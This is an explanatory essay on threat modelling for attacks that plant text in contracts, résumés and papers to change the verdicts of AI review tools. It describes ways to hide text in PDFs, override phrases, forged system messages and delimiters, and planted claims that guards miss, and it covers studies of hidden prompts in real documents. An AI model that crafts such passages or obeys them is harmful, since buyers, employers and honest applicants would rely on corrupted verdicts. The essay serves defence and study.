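# Attacks on the verdict of automated review systems: threat modelling for documents written to pass as clean

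## What an attack on a verdict is

An automated review system uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply, to read a document from an outside party and return a verdict on it. The verdict is the output someone acts on, such as a score, an accept or a reject, "clean" or "flagged", or the answer to a set question. Organisations use these systems to read contracts, job applications, research papers, court filings and source code. The document's author, meaning whoever wrote or supplied it, usually gains from one verdict and loses from another.

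An attack on the verdict is an attempt to get a favourable answer by adding text that influences the model, without changing the document's substance. The added text is a planted passage. A document that contains one to get a verdict its contents do not deserve is a hostile document, and the same document without the passage is its clean copy. Many of the usual security precautions do not prevent the attack, because the author does not break into a system or steal anything.

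### One contract, from file to signature

Suppose a company buys online services from many suppliers. Before it signs a contract, it wants to know whether the contract contains measurable service-level commitments, such as an uptime percentage or a maximum response time. A commitment counts if the company could later prove that the supplier missed it, so a general promise of good service does not count. The company's tool reads each contract and returns yes or no.

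Contract reviewers do ask this question. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, used a very similar one to test defences for contract review at the company Ivo. They chose it because the answer varies from contract to contract and usually depends on a single clause, and because measurable targets are close enough to general service language for a false claim to look plausible.

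Now a supplier sends a contract as a PDF. It contains only a vague promise, so the right answer is no, but the supplier wants a yes.

The tool first extracts the text from the file, which discards how the page looks. White type on a white page comes out as the same characters as any other line, so a file can contain hidden text, which software extracts but a person looking at the page does not see. Extraction also damages the text. Heimann and colleagues sampled 120 contracts from each of their two collections and found words broken by stray spaces in 90% of one sample and all of the other.

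Many tools then split the text into chunks because contracts are long. Heimann and colleagues mostly used chunks of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for the screening software they were testing. In their own collection of 683 contracts, the median contract took up 13 chunks and the longest took up 358.

For each chunk the tool assembles a prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, the buyer's question and the contract text. The model produces an answer. Ordinary code turns that answer into a field, here yes or no, and a further rule combines the 13 fields into one. For a question about whether a contract contains something, the natural rule is that a single yes is enough. That rule happens to suit the supplier. One planted passage in one chunk can produce the yes, and twelve noes from the other chunks do not count against it. An author who wanted a no would have a harder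 time, because the genuine clause may sit in a chunk that the planted passage never reaches. (The passages that Heimann and colleagues wrote do push towards "no", or towards no answer at all, so their results do not transfer directly to a supplier who wants a yes.)

At the end of the review, a purchasing manager gets a column of yes-or-no answers and either signs the contract or sends it back. She may never open the file, because the tool is meant to save her from reading it.

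### Instructions and material in one stream

Computer security separates confidentiality, which concerns who can obtain information, from integrity, which concerns whether a system and its results are as they should be. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines integrity as assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. The supplier does not violate integrity in this sense, because it modifies no part of the tool and sends what the buyer invited it to send. Definitions based on a model's outputs fit better, and under them an attack on a verdict is an integrity attack. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) treats attempts to control a model's outputs as central to integrity attacks, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) includes any manipulation that produces incorrect, biased or attacker-controlled predictions.

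Attackers usually use indirect prompt injection, which means placing text in material a model will read so that the model treats it as an instruction. Kai Greshake and colleagues classified such attacks in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated them on Bing Chat and on applications they had built. Unlike a direct injection, which the attacker types into the tool, an indirect one is planted by a third party and often harms the person using the tool.

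Why should a model obey a sentence in a contract? The formal description of a judging model makes it look as if it could not. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

R = P_θ(X, C)

where X is the material to be judged, C is the context (instructions, criteria, examples), P_θ is the model with its learned parameters θ, and R is the result. On paper X and C are separate arguments. In operation, as their own account of the scoring step has it, the model works on "the concatenated input and context". The two become one sequence, and usually only further tokens mark where the instructions stop and the contract starts. A database program can send a command and its data through separate slots, so that a customer's name never runs as a command. A language model has no such slot.

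In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) attribute indirect injection to the way generative models "combine the data and instruction channels". Developers can train a model to rank its operator's instructions above text from elsewhere, or put markers around untrusted text. Vassilev and colleagues list both among the available mitigations, but judge that current ones do not give full protection.

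Contracts are a difficult case because they consist largely of directives about what the parties shall and shall not do. Heimann and colleagues point out that some legitimate directives may now address AI reviewers. A rule telling the model to ignore everything that looks like an order would make it ignore much of the contract. The rule also wouldn't stop a passage that gives no order but falsely claims that someone has already settled the question.

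### A tool with nothing to steal

Much of the advice on prompt injection deals with data theft. In *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, Bush and Gray (2026) describe what security researchers call the lethal trifecta, in which a system has access to sensitive data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate externally. They advise that removing any one of the three can prevent catastrophic data loss.

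A buyer could restrict its tool as strictly as possible, giving the model no other supplier's contracts, no passwords, no network connection and no power to send or change anything. The model's only input would be one contract and one question, and its only output would be a yes or a no. These restrictions would leave a thief nothing worth stealing, but they would not protect the buyer from a supplier who only wants a yes.

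A contract review system cannot remove the remaining two parts of the trifecta. The untrusted content is the contract it has to review, and the output is the verdict it has to give. Isolation is still worth having because it limits the damage to a wrong answer about one contract, but it does not make a wrong answer less likely. Bush and Gray recognise this problem and warn that a compromised summary may look accurate.

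*Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)*, a report by the security firm PromptArmor, gives an example of the other kind of attack, aimed at users of Vincent, vLex's research assistant for lawyers. The researchers added white-on-white text to the bottom of a document, written as a quotation from a witness and containing web-page code. When a user uploaded the document and asked for the direct quotes, one to a line, Vincent included the false one, and the user's browser ran the code as if it belonged to vLex's own page. A copy of the vLex login screen then covered the chat and sent whatever the user typed into it to the attacker. PromptArmor did not claim to have broken into vLex's servers or leaked data between customers, and vLex fixed the flaws before publication.

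The attacker in this case wanted passwords and used the model's answer only to deliver the attack, which depended on the browser running what the model wrote. A tool that displays its output as plain text would not have shown the login screen. It would still have listed a quotation that no witness gave, which is a separate problem for a lawyer who relied on the list, and fixing the display would not solve it.

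The law firm Jones Walker, in a 2026 commentary on Mondaq, dates the finding to December 2025 and ranks it well above two attempts to plant instructions in court filings. It advises firms to rank their AI tools "by what they can execute, not by what they can read". That advice is sound for stolen credentials but misleading as a general ranking, because it puts the isolated contract tool last, however much money depends on the tool's approval. The firm also recommends checking documents where they enter, which does apply to verdicts.

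### False cleans, false flags and the flip rate

The supplier wants a false clean, which is a verdict that passes a document the system should have flagged or rejected. In the contract example, this is a yes for a contract with no measurable commitment. The opposite error, a false flag, is a no for a contract that has one. Each counts as one mistake in an accuracy figure, but different people bear the consequences.

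A false flag delays an honest supplier by some days and takes an hour of the buyer's lawyer's time. Somebody usually discovers the error, because they open the contract and find the clause. A false clean harms the buyer later, perhaps after a year, when the service fails and the contract offers no remedy. Nobody checks the contract before then, because the tool passed it. If one false clean costs the buyer as much as fifty unnecessary readings, a check that raises forty false flags to prevent one false clean is worthwhile for the buyer, though the forty suppliers it delays may disagree.

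False flags may also fall on the same suppliers each time. Heimann and colleagues tested guards, which are classifiers or models that check a document for planted passages before or alongside the review. They found that up to 97% of the variation in a guard's scores came from which contract it was scoring, not from what they had inserted. They infer that parties with longer or more heavily formatted contracts could get worse service for reasons unrelated to risk. They also warn that a person who sees too many false flags stops taking them seriously (alert fatigue), and then documents wrongly judged clean get through as well.

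The flip rate measures how much a planted passage achieves. It is the share of hostile documents that get a different verdict from their clean copies, in the author's favour. A count of false cleans does not measure this, because the tool also makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a buyer takes ten contracts, none of which has a measurable commitment, so the right answer for each is "no". The buyer runs the ten clean copies through the tool, adds a planted passage to each, and runs them again.

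| Verdict on the clean copy | Verdict on the hostile document | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 5 |
| No | No | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |

Five of the ten contracts moved from no to yes, so the flip rate is 50%. A tester who skipped the clean copies would count six yeses and report 60%, blaming the passage for a mistake the tool makes without it. A tester who compared only the totals would see the yeses rise from two to six and report 40%, because the contract that moved from yes to no cancels one of the flips. Only the eight contracts whose clean copies got a no could flip in the supplier's favour, and five out of eight is 62.5%. Because the same ten contracts can produce all four figures, a buyer needs to know the denominator to make much sense of a vendor's percentage.

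Even the 50% may include some noise, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt and any added paragraph changes the text a little. Heimann and colleagues faced the same problem, though they measured guards rather than verdicts. They compared each altered contract with its original, and they also inserted harmless paragraphs, including an ordinary clause about giving notice, to see what an edit does by itself.

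### From spam filters to NIST's taxonomy

People were measuring something close to a flip rate twenty years ago. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied spammers who left the advertisement alone and added words typical of legitimate email. One of the two filters they attacked, naive Bayes, adds up a score over the words xᵢ of a message:

log [P(spam | X) / P(legit | X)] = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)]

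One spam filter sums a weight for each word in a message, and words more common in legitimate mail than in spam have negative weights. An attacker who adds enough of these words can bring the total below the spam threshold, whatever else the message contains. The other filter, a maximum entropy model, learns its weights differently but also sums them.

Lowd and Meek trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They held the share of legitimate mail that each filter blocked at 10%, because a filter's operator can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. From the filters' weights, they estimated that a spammer with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer to each message. That half counts only messages that the filter blocked before the words were added. Random dictionary words made a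 message look more like spam, but words far more frequent in news articles or Usenet posts than in spam worked well. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed only 30 words.

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) set out general terms for such attacks, using a network intrusion detector as their example. An integrity attack gets intrusions classified as normal. An availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes effectively unusable, and its operators may switch it off. They also distinguished causative attacks, which tamper with the training data, from exploratory ones, which look for inputs that the finished system gets wrong. The supplier's attack is an exploratory integrity attack. Barreno and colleagues also noted that people who see responses such as "request denied" can use them to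 map what a system accepts. A supplier who gets a contract back and may resubmit it is in much the same position.

Later work kept this scheme. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) describes integrity violations as malicious samples that pass for legitimate, and adds that availability violations can also make legitimate samples look malicious. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) applied the scheme to documents, with an attacker who crafts a malicious PDF against an existing malware detector. Language models changed the kind of text that works, because they can interpret a planted sentence as a statement of their task, whereas a spam filter only adds a good word's weight to a sum.

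NIST's current taxonomy, published in March 2025, has no separate name for an attack on a verdict. Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks by type of system. For predictive systems such as spam filters, the relevant entry is "evasion" (NISTAML.022), under integrity violations. The index has no evasion entry for generative systems, and the nearest is "indirect prompt injection" (NISTAML.015), which appears under availability, integrity and privacy. Their discussion of its integrity form uses a different code, NISTAML.027, listed in the index as "misaligned outputs". The examples there are wrong summaries, answers the attacker has specified and the suppression of sources. None concerns an author whose own document is being judged. An auditor who needs a label can file a hostile contract as indirect prompt injection under integrity violations, but should check the code again later. Since June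 2025, NIST's web page for the taxonomy has carried a note of an error on page x, which contains part of the index, with the correction left to a future revision.

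## Describing the author: motive, knowledge and how common attacks are

A label from NIST's taxonomy tells a buyer what kind of attack a hostile contract is, but not whether to expect one. That depends on the author. An applicant who sends one résumé to eighty employers and a supplier who negotiates one large contract could plant much the same sentence, but they know different things about the reader and have different amounts to lose. Six questions describe an author well enough to plan a defence:

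- What is a changed verdict worth to the author?
- How much of the file does the author control?
- What does the author know about the tool?
- Can the author buy the same product and rehearse on it?
- Will a person read the document as well?
- What does discovery cost the author?

### Control, knowledge and rehearsal

Most authors control the whole file. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), a defence and test set for résumé screening, assumes the applicant controls the document's text, styling, metadata and character encoding, but not the employer's instructions, code or model. An author has slightly less control over a negotiated contract, because both sides edit it. A buyer who compares each draft with the last one will see a new paragraph, provided the comparison includes hidden text.

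Knowledge of the tool varies more. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, assume an applicant who knows that employers use automated screening but cannot see a particular system's prompt or send it test documents. That is realistic for most applicants, who have no reason to buy recruitment software, but less so for a supplier, which has its own contracts to review and may already pay for the same product. Such a supplier can run its draft through the tool, read the answer, reword a passage and try again. The spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiments had the same advantage because they could send test messages.

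Anyone submitting a research paper can test an attack beforehand almost for free, since a reviewer who uses a model may well use a public chatbot. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (Torrielli, 2025) describes uploading altered papers to ChatGPT and Gemini through their ordinary web pages, as a reviewer would.

The templates that Heimann and colleagues wrote for attacks on contract review suggest that an author who cannot rehearse is not much worse off. Most of the templates require only the subject of the buyer's question and the false statement that the author wants on record. A supplier of online services can guess that buyers ask about service levels. Only a template that imitates the tool's internal messages requires the exact name of the field that the tool fills in, and a supplier with its own licence might learn that name if the product comes with standard questions. Keeping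 the prompt secret therefore protects a buyer against only a few kinds of passage.

### Text for any model that might read it

An author can plant a passage without knowing whether a tool is in use, because the passage takes a minute to add and does nothing until a model reads it. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, thinks the first example dates from early 2023, when Mark Riedl convinced Microsoft's Bing that he was an expert on time travel.

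The best-known cases come from research. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden instructions in 17 preprints (manuscripts not yet formally peer reviewed). The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University, and most of the papers were in computer science. The instructions were one to three sentences long, in white or very small type, and asked any model reading the paper for a favourable review.

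Many academic conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, so these authors were writing for AI reviewers that were not supposed to be used. A co-author at KAIST told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was inappropriate because it encouraged positive reviews despite the ban, and that the paper would be withdrawn from an upcoming conference. A co-author at Waseda defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers", saying that the text affects only those who break the rule. This defence is weak because a request for praise benefits the author without exposing anyone. A passage meant to expose a lazy reviewer would make the model write something that an editor could recognise.

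A ban is also a poor guide to how likely a model is to read the author's paper. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) describes model-written reviews as "mostly forbidden - widely applied" and notes how hard it is to prove that a model wrote one. Torrielli cites estimates that 15% to 21% of reviews at major AI conferences involved AI. If a paper has three reviewers who decide independently, the chance that at least one used AI is 39% to 51%. The chance that a model read the paper is lower, because some reviewers may have used AI only to polish their own wording.

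The researchers who hid prompts in their preprints needed little skill. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists the wording found in 18 preprints. Seven contain the same short instruction, and three others share a longer one word for word, which suggests that the researchers copied the wording from each other or from a common source.

### When planting a passage pays

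Whether a person will also read the document affects how an author hides the passage. In résumé screening, Barach points out, a recruiter may open the file, which pushes the applicant towards hidden text. The applicant then faces what Barach calls a "concealment dilemma". Rewording an instruction can get it past a filter that looks for known phrases, but software can detect hidden text whatever its wording. Leaving the instruction visible avoids that check but risks a recruiter reading it. Barach's detector missed 4 of 72 synthetic hostile résumés, and all four had reworded instructions in plain view.

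The dilemma is less of a problem for a supplier, because the attack can be a visible passage that looks normal in a contract. Heimann and colleagues wrote one of their templates as a drafting note to the other side's lawyers. They observe that its practical advantage is deniability, since genuine notes like this do get left in contracts. If the buyer complains, the supplier can call the note an oversight, whereas white text on a white page would be harder to explain.

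The answers to the six questions come together in one inequality. Planting a passage pays when

p × G > d × L

where p is the chance that the passage changes the verdict, G is what the changed verdict is worth to the author, d is the chance that somebody discovers the passage, and L is the penalty if they do. When the author isn't sure that a tool is in use, p is itself a product: the chance that a model reads the document, multiplied by the flip rate when one does.

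The numbers in this table are invented, and serve only to show how the inequality works.

| Author and passage | p | G | p × G | d | L | d × L | Pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant, hidden list of skills | 2% | $2,000 | $40 | 1% | $1,000 | $10 | Yes |
| Supplier, hidden instruction | 20% | $50,000 | $10,000 | 10% | $300,000 | $30,000 | No |
| Supplier, visible drafting note | 10% | $50,000 | $5,000 | 15% | $20,000 | $3,000 | Yes |

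The applicant's passage hardly ever works, but it is worth trying because the penalty is so small. An employer who catches it will probably just reject an applicant it might have rejected anyway. The supplier has far more to gain but still loses by hiding an instruction, since it could lose the customer and its reputation if the buyer finds it. The hidden instruction would have to change the verdict more than 60% of the time to pay ($30,000 divided by $50,000). The drafting note works half as often and the buyer finds it more often, but it pays because the supplier can explain it away.

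Time also affects d, because someone may reread the document later. An employer may never look at a résumé again after deciding on it, but a buyer will read a contract closely when the service fails, and the planted passage will still be there. Sending the same résumé to eighty employers multiplies both sides of the inequality by eighty, so it doesn't change the result unless the employers tell each other what they find. A vendor that serves many of them could share its findings and so raise the penalty, but an innocent applicant flagged by mistake would then be flagged at other employers too.

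The inequality assumes that authors consider only the money they could gain or lose, and it leaves out the reasons most people don't plant passages. It is still useful for comparing authors. Someone whose document would pass anyway gains nothing from a planted passage but takes the same risk as someone whose document would fail, so the temptation is greatest for authors who expect to fail.

### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

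Zhang and colleagues (May 2026) provide the best field measurement of how many authors do this. They worked with the recruitment software company hireEZ, which supplied résumés with personal details removed. Their detector looked for hidden text, then asked a language model whether somebody had hidden it on purpose. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

| | Applicant-matching product | Applicant tracking systems |
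|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Flagged | 993 | 1,037 |
| Rate | 1.19% | 0.91% |
| Flagged résumés with no explicit instruction | 90.5% | 95.7% |

The detailed figures show a rise followed by a fall, whereas the abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. In the tracking systems, which employers use to store and sort applications, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023 and reached about 1.2% in both halves of 2024. By the second half of 2025 it had fallen to 0.67%, within its earlier range. The matching product's rate also fell, from around 1.5% to 1.0%. Zhang and colleagues guess that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall.

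By their estimate, the number of flagged résumés in the matching product still kept growing, because the total number of résumés grew faster than the rate fell. An employer deciding how many people it needs to check flagged résumés should use the number rather than the rate.

Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden qualifications but no instructions. Applicants hid lists of skills, certificates, work experience, or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Explicit instructions appeared in roughly 140 résumés, about one in every 1,400 examined. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields, such as skills and education, and match those against the job. An instruction may get lost in that sorting, whereas a hidden skill ends up in the skills field. Instructions were more common in the newer collection (9.5% of flagged résumés,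 against 4.3%), which may be an early sign of a change.

Hidden keywords also predate language-model screening. The researchers found them in résumés from 2019, when applicants were presumably trying to influence keyword searches. The 1% therefore includes applicants who hide text from people to influence any kind of software, so it overestimates how many try to give orders to a language model.

From a manual check of résumés in the newer collection, Zhang and colleagues estimate that 86.1% of the detector's flags were correct. The wrong ones included decorative text in the background colour and bits of watermark left by file converters, so an applicant can submit hidden text without knowing it. If the same precision holds for both collections, the 2,030 flags represent about 1,750 real cases, which lowers the rate from 1% to 0.89%.

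The detector also misses cases, which biases the estimate downward. The researchers call their rates conservative lower bounds, partly because they inspected 100 résumés that two different detectors had passed and found nothing hidden. But finding none in 100 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, three times the prevalence they report, so the inspection was too small to show that the detectors missed few cases. "About 1%" is a fair summary, though the true rate could be higher or lower. It covers only hidden text, not false claims in visible text.

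The count also calls for caution because hireEZ sells recruitment software and now runs the detectors in its products, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem. The researchers released their code, but privacy and contract terms prevent the release of the résumés, so nobody else can repeat the count. The study also has no data on who got an interview, so it shows that applicants try these attacks but not how often they succeed.

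The applicants' profile gives an employer little to act on. Holders of master's degrees had slightly higher rates than holders of bachelor's degrees (1.26% against 1.07% in the newer collection). People with doctorates had the lowest rates, but these were based on only seven cases in one collection and five in the other. Technology workers accounted for the most flagged résumés because there were so many of them, and their rate was close to the average. Zhang and colleagues warn employers not to prejudge applicants by group, and differences this small would be a poor basis for doing so.

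Nobody has published a comparable count for contracts. Heimann and colleagues report "few documented examples" of prompt injection in the wild, so they had to write their own. The lack of cases is weak evidence that suppliers behave well, because automated contract review is fairly new and most contracts are confidential, so journalists cannot search them as Nikkei's reporters searched preprints. A buyer can search its own archive, however, and Barach recommends running a detector over documents a system has already processed to estimate how much manipulated material has gone through.

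### When many applicants plant passages

If planting a passage helps one applicant, others may do the same, and they then compete with each other. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested this with a single job advertisement for an IT support specialist and pools of ten synthetic résumés. They added one of two sentences to some of the résumés, either a line of praise for the candidate or an instruction to place the candidate above everyone else. A model then ranked each pool from 1 to 10, with the résumés in random order.

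In the first test, all ten candidates had five years' experience, and one had a planted sentence, either praise or an instruction. With DeepSeek-V3.2, that candidate rose by an average of 4.2 places with the praise and 4.1 with the instruction, and moved up in about 86% of rounds with either. The praise had little effect on GPT-4o-mini (0.6 places on average, with a rise in 7% of rounds), but the instruction often worked (2.4 places and 60%). Neither model is among the strongest current ones, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

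As more candidates used the sentence, each gained less. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the share of candidates who moved up fell almost to zero once about 80% of the pool used it. Baxi and colleagues conclude that competition removes the sentence's value.

Much of this fall is simple arithmetic. Candidates of equal quality start at 5.5 on average, the middle of ten places. If k of them have the sentence, the best they can do together is to fill the top k places, where the average rank is (k + 1)/2. Their average gain therefore cannot exceed

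5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2

which is 4.5 places for one candidate, 2.5 for five, 1 for eight and 0 for all ten. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a lone candidate nearly the maximum. No model, however gullible, could give eight candidates more than one place each on average.

Applicants may still use the sentence. Baxi and colleagues compare each candidate's rank with her rank in a pool where nobody plants anything, but an applicant has to decide based on what her rivals are doing. Suppose that every résumé with the sentence beats every résumé without it, and that m of her nine rivals use it. Her average rank is (m + 2)/2 if she joins them and (m + 11)/2 if she doesn't, so joining improves it by 4.5 places whatever m is. When all nine rivals use the sentence, joining them only gets her back to the middle, but refusing puts her last. Widespread use therefore hurts honest applicants most and gives them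 a reason to copy the others. The experiments did not measure this effect on candidates without the sentence.

The pressure is weaker if only first place counts. Under the same assumption, using the sentence raises her chance of coming first by 90 percentage points when no rival uses it, and by 10 points when all nine do.

Baxi and colleagues also mixed five candidates who had ten years' experience with five who had five years'. They report that differences in quality weaken the attack on average. This holds for the line of praise, but not for the instruction with DeepSeek-V3.2. In that case, the instruction lifted less experienced candidates by 6.5 places on average and more experienced ones by 2.0, which together average slightly more than the 4.1 places in the equal pool. The less experienced candidates have more room to rise, and they are also the ones an employer would least want to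 move up.

At the rate in the hireEZ data, about one résumé in a pool of 100 real applicants would contain hidden text, so an applicant who plants a passage today has few rivals doing the same. The planted sentences worked best under those conditions, although most real applicants who hide text hide qualifications, which these experiments did not test. Competition among attackers does not protect a contract buyer whose tool gives a yes-or-no verdict, because the tool can approve fifty suppliers if they all plant a passage, whereas only one applicant can be ranked first.

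### Authors, reviewers and organisers

In peer review, the author's chances also depend on what reviewers and organisers do. Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, describe this strategic interaction with their Author-Reviewer-Organizer framework. Authors want acceptance and can hide instructions in a paper. Reviewers want to save effort and may give the paper to a chatbot. Organisers want sound reviews and can hide their own instructions, for example to make a model refuse the task or insert a marker phrase into its review. In their experiments, chatbots usually followed both authors' and organisers' instructions.

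Conference organisers have begun hiding prompts in papers to catch reviewers who misuse language models. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that NeurIPS reviewers complained about hidden prompts in the papers they received, and that a similar effort at ICML 2026 caught hundreds of reviewers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, objected that a trap which presumes bad faith damages the relationship reviewing depends on.

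Torrielli describes what each party wants without putting numbers on it, but the inequality shows that the organisers' trap for reviewers also discourages authors. If reviewers fear getting caught, fewer of them will use a chatbot. A hidden request for praise is then less likely to reach a model, so p falls and planting the request becomes less attractive.

The organisers' trap works only while models obey hidden text. Torrielli points out that organisers and authors rely on the same weakness, and he calls the result "a fragile equilibrium". A model that learns to ignore authors' hidden instructions will also ignore the organisers'. The trap also makes attribution harder, because an editor who finds hidden text in a submission has to check that the conference didn't add it before accusing the author.

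Torrielli says that the framework applies to other kinds of evaluation, but the roles change when a company reviews contracts. The buyer chose the tool and told its staff to use it, so it is both organiser and reviewer, and nobody breaks a rule by letting a model read the contract. A supplier can safely assume that a model will read what it sends. The buyer cannot make that less likely without giving up the tool, so it can only try to change the flip rate, the chance of discovery and the penalty.

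## Listing the ways a passage can change the verdict

A buyer who wants to raise the chance of discovery and lower the flip rate has to know what kinds of passage to expect. Passages differ in whether a person looking at the document can see them and in what they do to the review. These differences are independent, because a supplier can print the same sentence in black or, to hide it, in white.

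### How the page and the extracted text come apart

A PDF file stores a page as a series of drawing commands. A typical command puts certain characters at certain coordinates in a given font, size and colour. A viewer carries out the commands and paints the page, whereas a text extractor collects the characters and usually ignores how they look. An author who stops the characters from showing therefore leaves the extracted text as it was. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, lists ways of doing this in PDF files and web pages, and Barach covers others that use metadata and character codes. An author can:

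- set the type in the background colour or make it fully transparent
- shrink the type until a line of text looks like a thin rule or disappears
- place the text beyond the visible edge of the page, put an image on top of it, or clip its visible area to nothing
- put the text on a layer that viewers do not display, or use a PDF setting that draws letters with neither outline nor fill
- write in the file's metadata or in comments, which the page does not show (comments in source code offer a similar place)
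- insert characters of zero width, or supply a font that draws a blank for every letter

Some passages fall between visible and hidden. Barach includes look-alike letters, where the author replaces a Latin letter with one from another alphabet that looks the same. A person reads the sentence normally, but a filter searching for a known phrase doesn't find it. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, include acrostics, in which everybody can see the letters but few people notice the message they spell.

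Whether the model receives hidden text also depends on the extractor. Murray reports that pdftotext, a common extraction program, skips text on a switched-off layer and text outside the file's outermost page boundary, but that ChatGPT could read both. A buyer who checks contracts with one program and reviews them with another may therefore miss a passage that reaches the model. Reading an image of the page instead removes most hidden text, but Murray's character-recognition software could still read very nearly white type on a white page, so he had to blur faint regions to bring it closer to human sight. Text extraction also misses words inside a picture, which a person can easily read.

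Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out that extracting a document's text removes the evidence that any of it was hidden. A check on the extracted text can examine only the wording. That may be enough to catch an order to ignore previous instructions, but a hidden list of skills is odd only because the author hid it.

If a purchasing manager never opens the file, a passage on page 31 works as well in black type as in white. The colour matters when somebody does open the file, and it determines which checks can find the passage. Heimann and colleagues left hidden text out of their experiments because they regard it as a problem for the software that prepares the document. Their classes concern wording, so an author could hide a passage of any class.

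### Passages that give instructions

Heimann and colleagues wrote twelve attack templates for contracts, nine of which give instructions to an automated reader. Some are meant to produce a false answer, some to prevent an answer, and one to control which text the answer may cite. The supplier in the running example would have to reverse these instructions to get a "yes".

In a direct override, the crudest class, the author orders the model to ignore its earlier instructions and record a specified answer. An honest contract contains nothing like this. One version asks the model to return no answer and report that it could not review the document. A blank helps the supplier only if the buyer's software or staff treat an unanswered question as no objection, but a reported technical failure is easy to dismiss near a deadline.

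An author can also imitate the tool. In one template, a forged system message states that an earlier stage of the review has already verified the field and that re-analysis is disabled. The model cannot check this claim because it has only the text it is given. Another template forges the delimiters, the markers a tool uses to show where a contract begins and ends. The author writes a closing marker inside the contract, followed by fake instructions, so that the contract seems to end early and the instructions seem to come from the developer. Ordinary code can check for this because the developer knows the exact markers.

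Two other classes are written the way a lawyer would write. One is the drafting note, which tells the other side's counsel that the parties settled the subject in correspondence and left it out of this copy, then says what automated tools should record. Real contracts contain leftover notes like this, so a buyer could also get a wrong verdict on a contract from an honest supplier who forgot to delete one.

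The operative clause is an order written as a term of the contract. The parties "agree" that any AI system reviewing the document shall record a specified conclusion, whatever the other provisions say. Heimann and colleagues expect a party drafting an agreement to use this form in practice. The clause is only a proposal when the tool reads it, because the buyer has not yet signed, and even after signature it would bind only the parties. But a model that treats "shall" as an instruction may follow it anyway.

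The template that limits citations requires any summary on the subject to cite one section as its only source, but doesn't dictate the answer. This attack partly targets the person who checks the tool, who follows the citation to the supplier's best paragraph and never sees the exclusion twenty pages later. If a tool reads each chunk separately, the limit can affect only the chunk that contains it, so it should matter more when one model call reads the whole contract or combines findings from several chunks.

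A scope directive declares that certain provisions are outside any review and that summaries should omit them. It could help a supplier whose contract contains a bad clause that the buyer's tool is looking for, such as an unlimited right to raise prices. Only one of the thirteen chunks contains the clause, so if the tool omits it there, it will report nothing wrong in that chunk and, accurately, nothing wrong in the other twelve. The supplier can improve its chances by putting the directive next to the clause, although it can't be sure where the tool will divide the text. The directive is of little use to a supplier who needs one yes among the thirteen answers, because omitting a provision doesn't produce a yes.

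### Passages that instruct nobody

The remaining three templates contain no instructions and don't address a reader. Two state that lawyers for both sides have already reviewed the provisions in question. One of these adds that the lawyers confirmed the false conclusion, and the other adds that nothing remains to be determined. The third states that the terms are in a side letter, a separate document between the parties, and are excluded from the agreement for purposes of review.

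Heimann and colleagues designed the side-letter claim to pair with the scope directive. Both have the same subject and desired result, but the directive is an instruction to leave something out, whereas the claim is only a statement that it is somewhere else. Guards look for instructions, so they mostly miss such claims. Heimann and colleagues think a sophisticated counterparty would prefer these claims to directives.

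A supplier can also use the side letter to get a yes. It can write that measurable response times appear in a separate letter, and a model asked about service-level commitments may treat that as confirmation. A lawyer would ask to see the letter. If it doesn't exist, or if another clause makes the contract the parties' entire agreement, the buyer may have no commitment to enforce.

With planted data, the author supplies material and the model draws the conclusion. Hidden skills, the most common planted passages in the hireEZ résumés, work this way. Zhang and colleagues note that hidden skills, as plain text, are indistinguishable from legitimate résumé content.

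Contracts differ from résumés here because a contract partly creates the facts it describes. An applicant who falsely claims ten years' experience still lacks the experience. But a supplier who writes that its service will be available 99.9% of every month has made a commitment, even if it doesn't intend to keep it, so "yes" becomes the right answer. To get an undeserved "yes", the supplier needs figures, possibly accurate ones, that look like a commitment but bind nobody, such as last year's measured uptime, response times given as examples, or a table that another clause makes non-binding.

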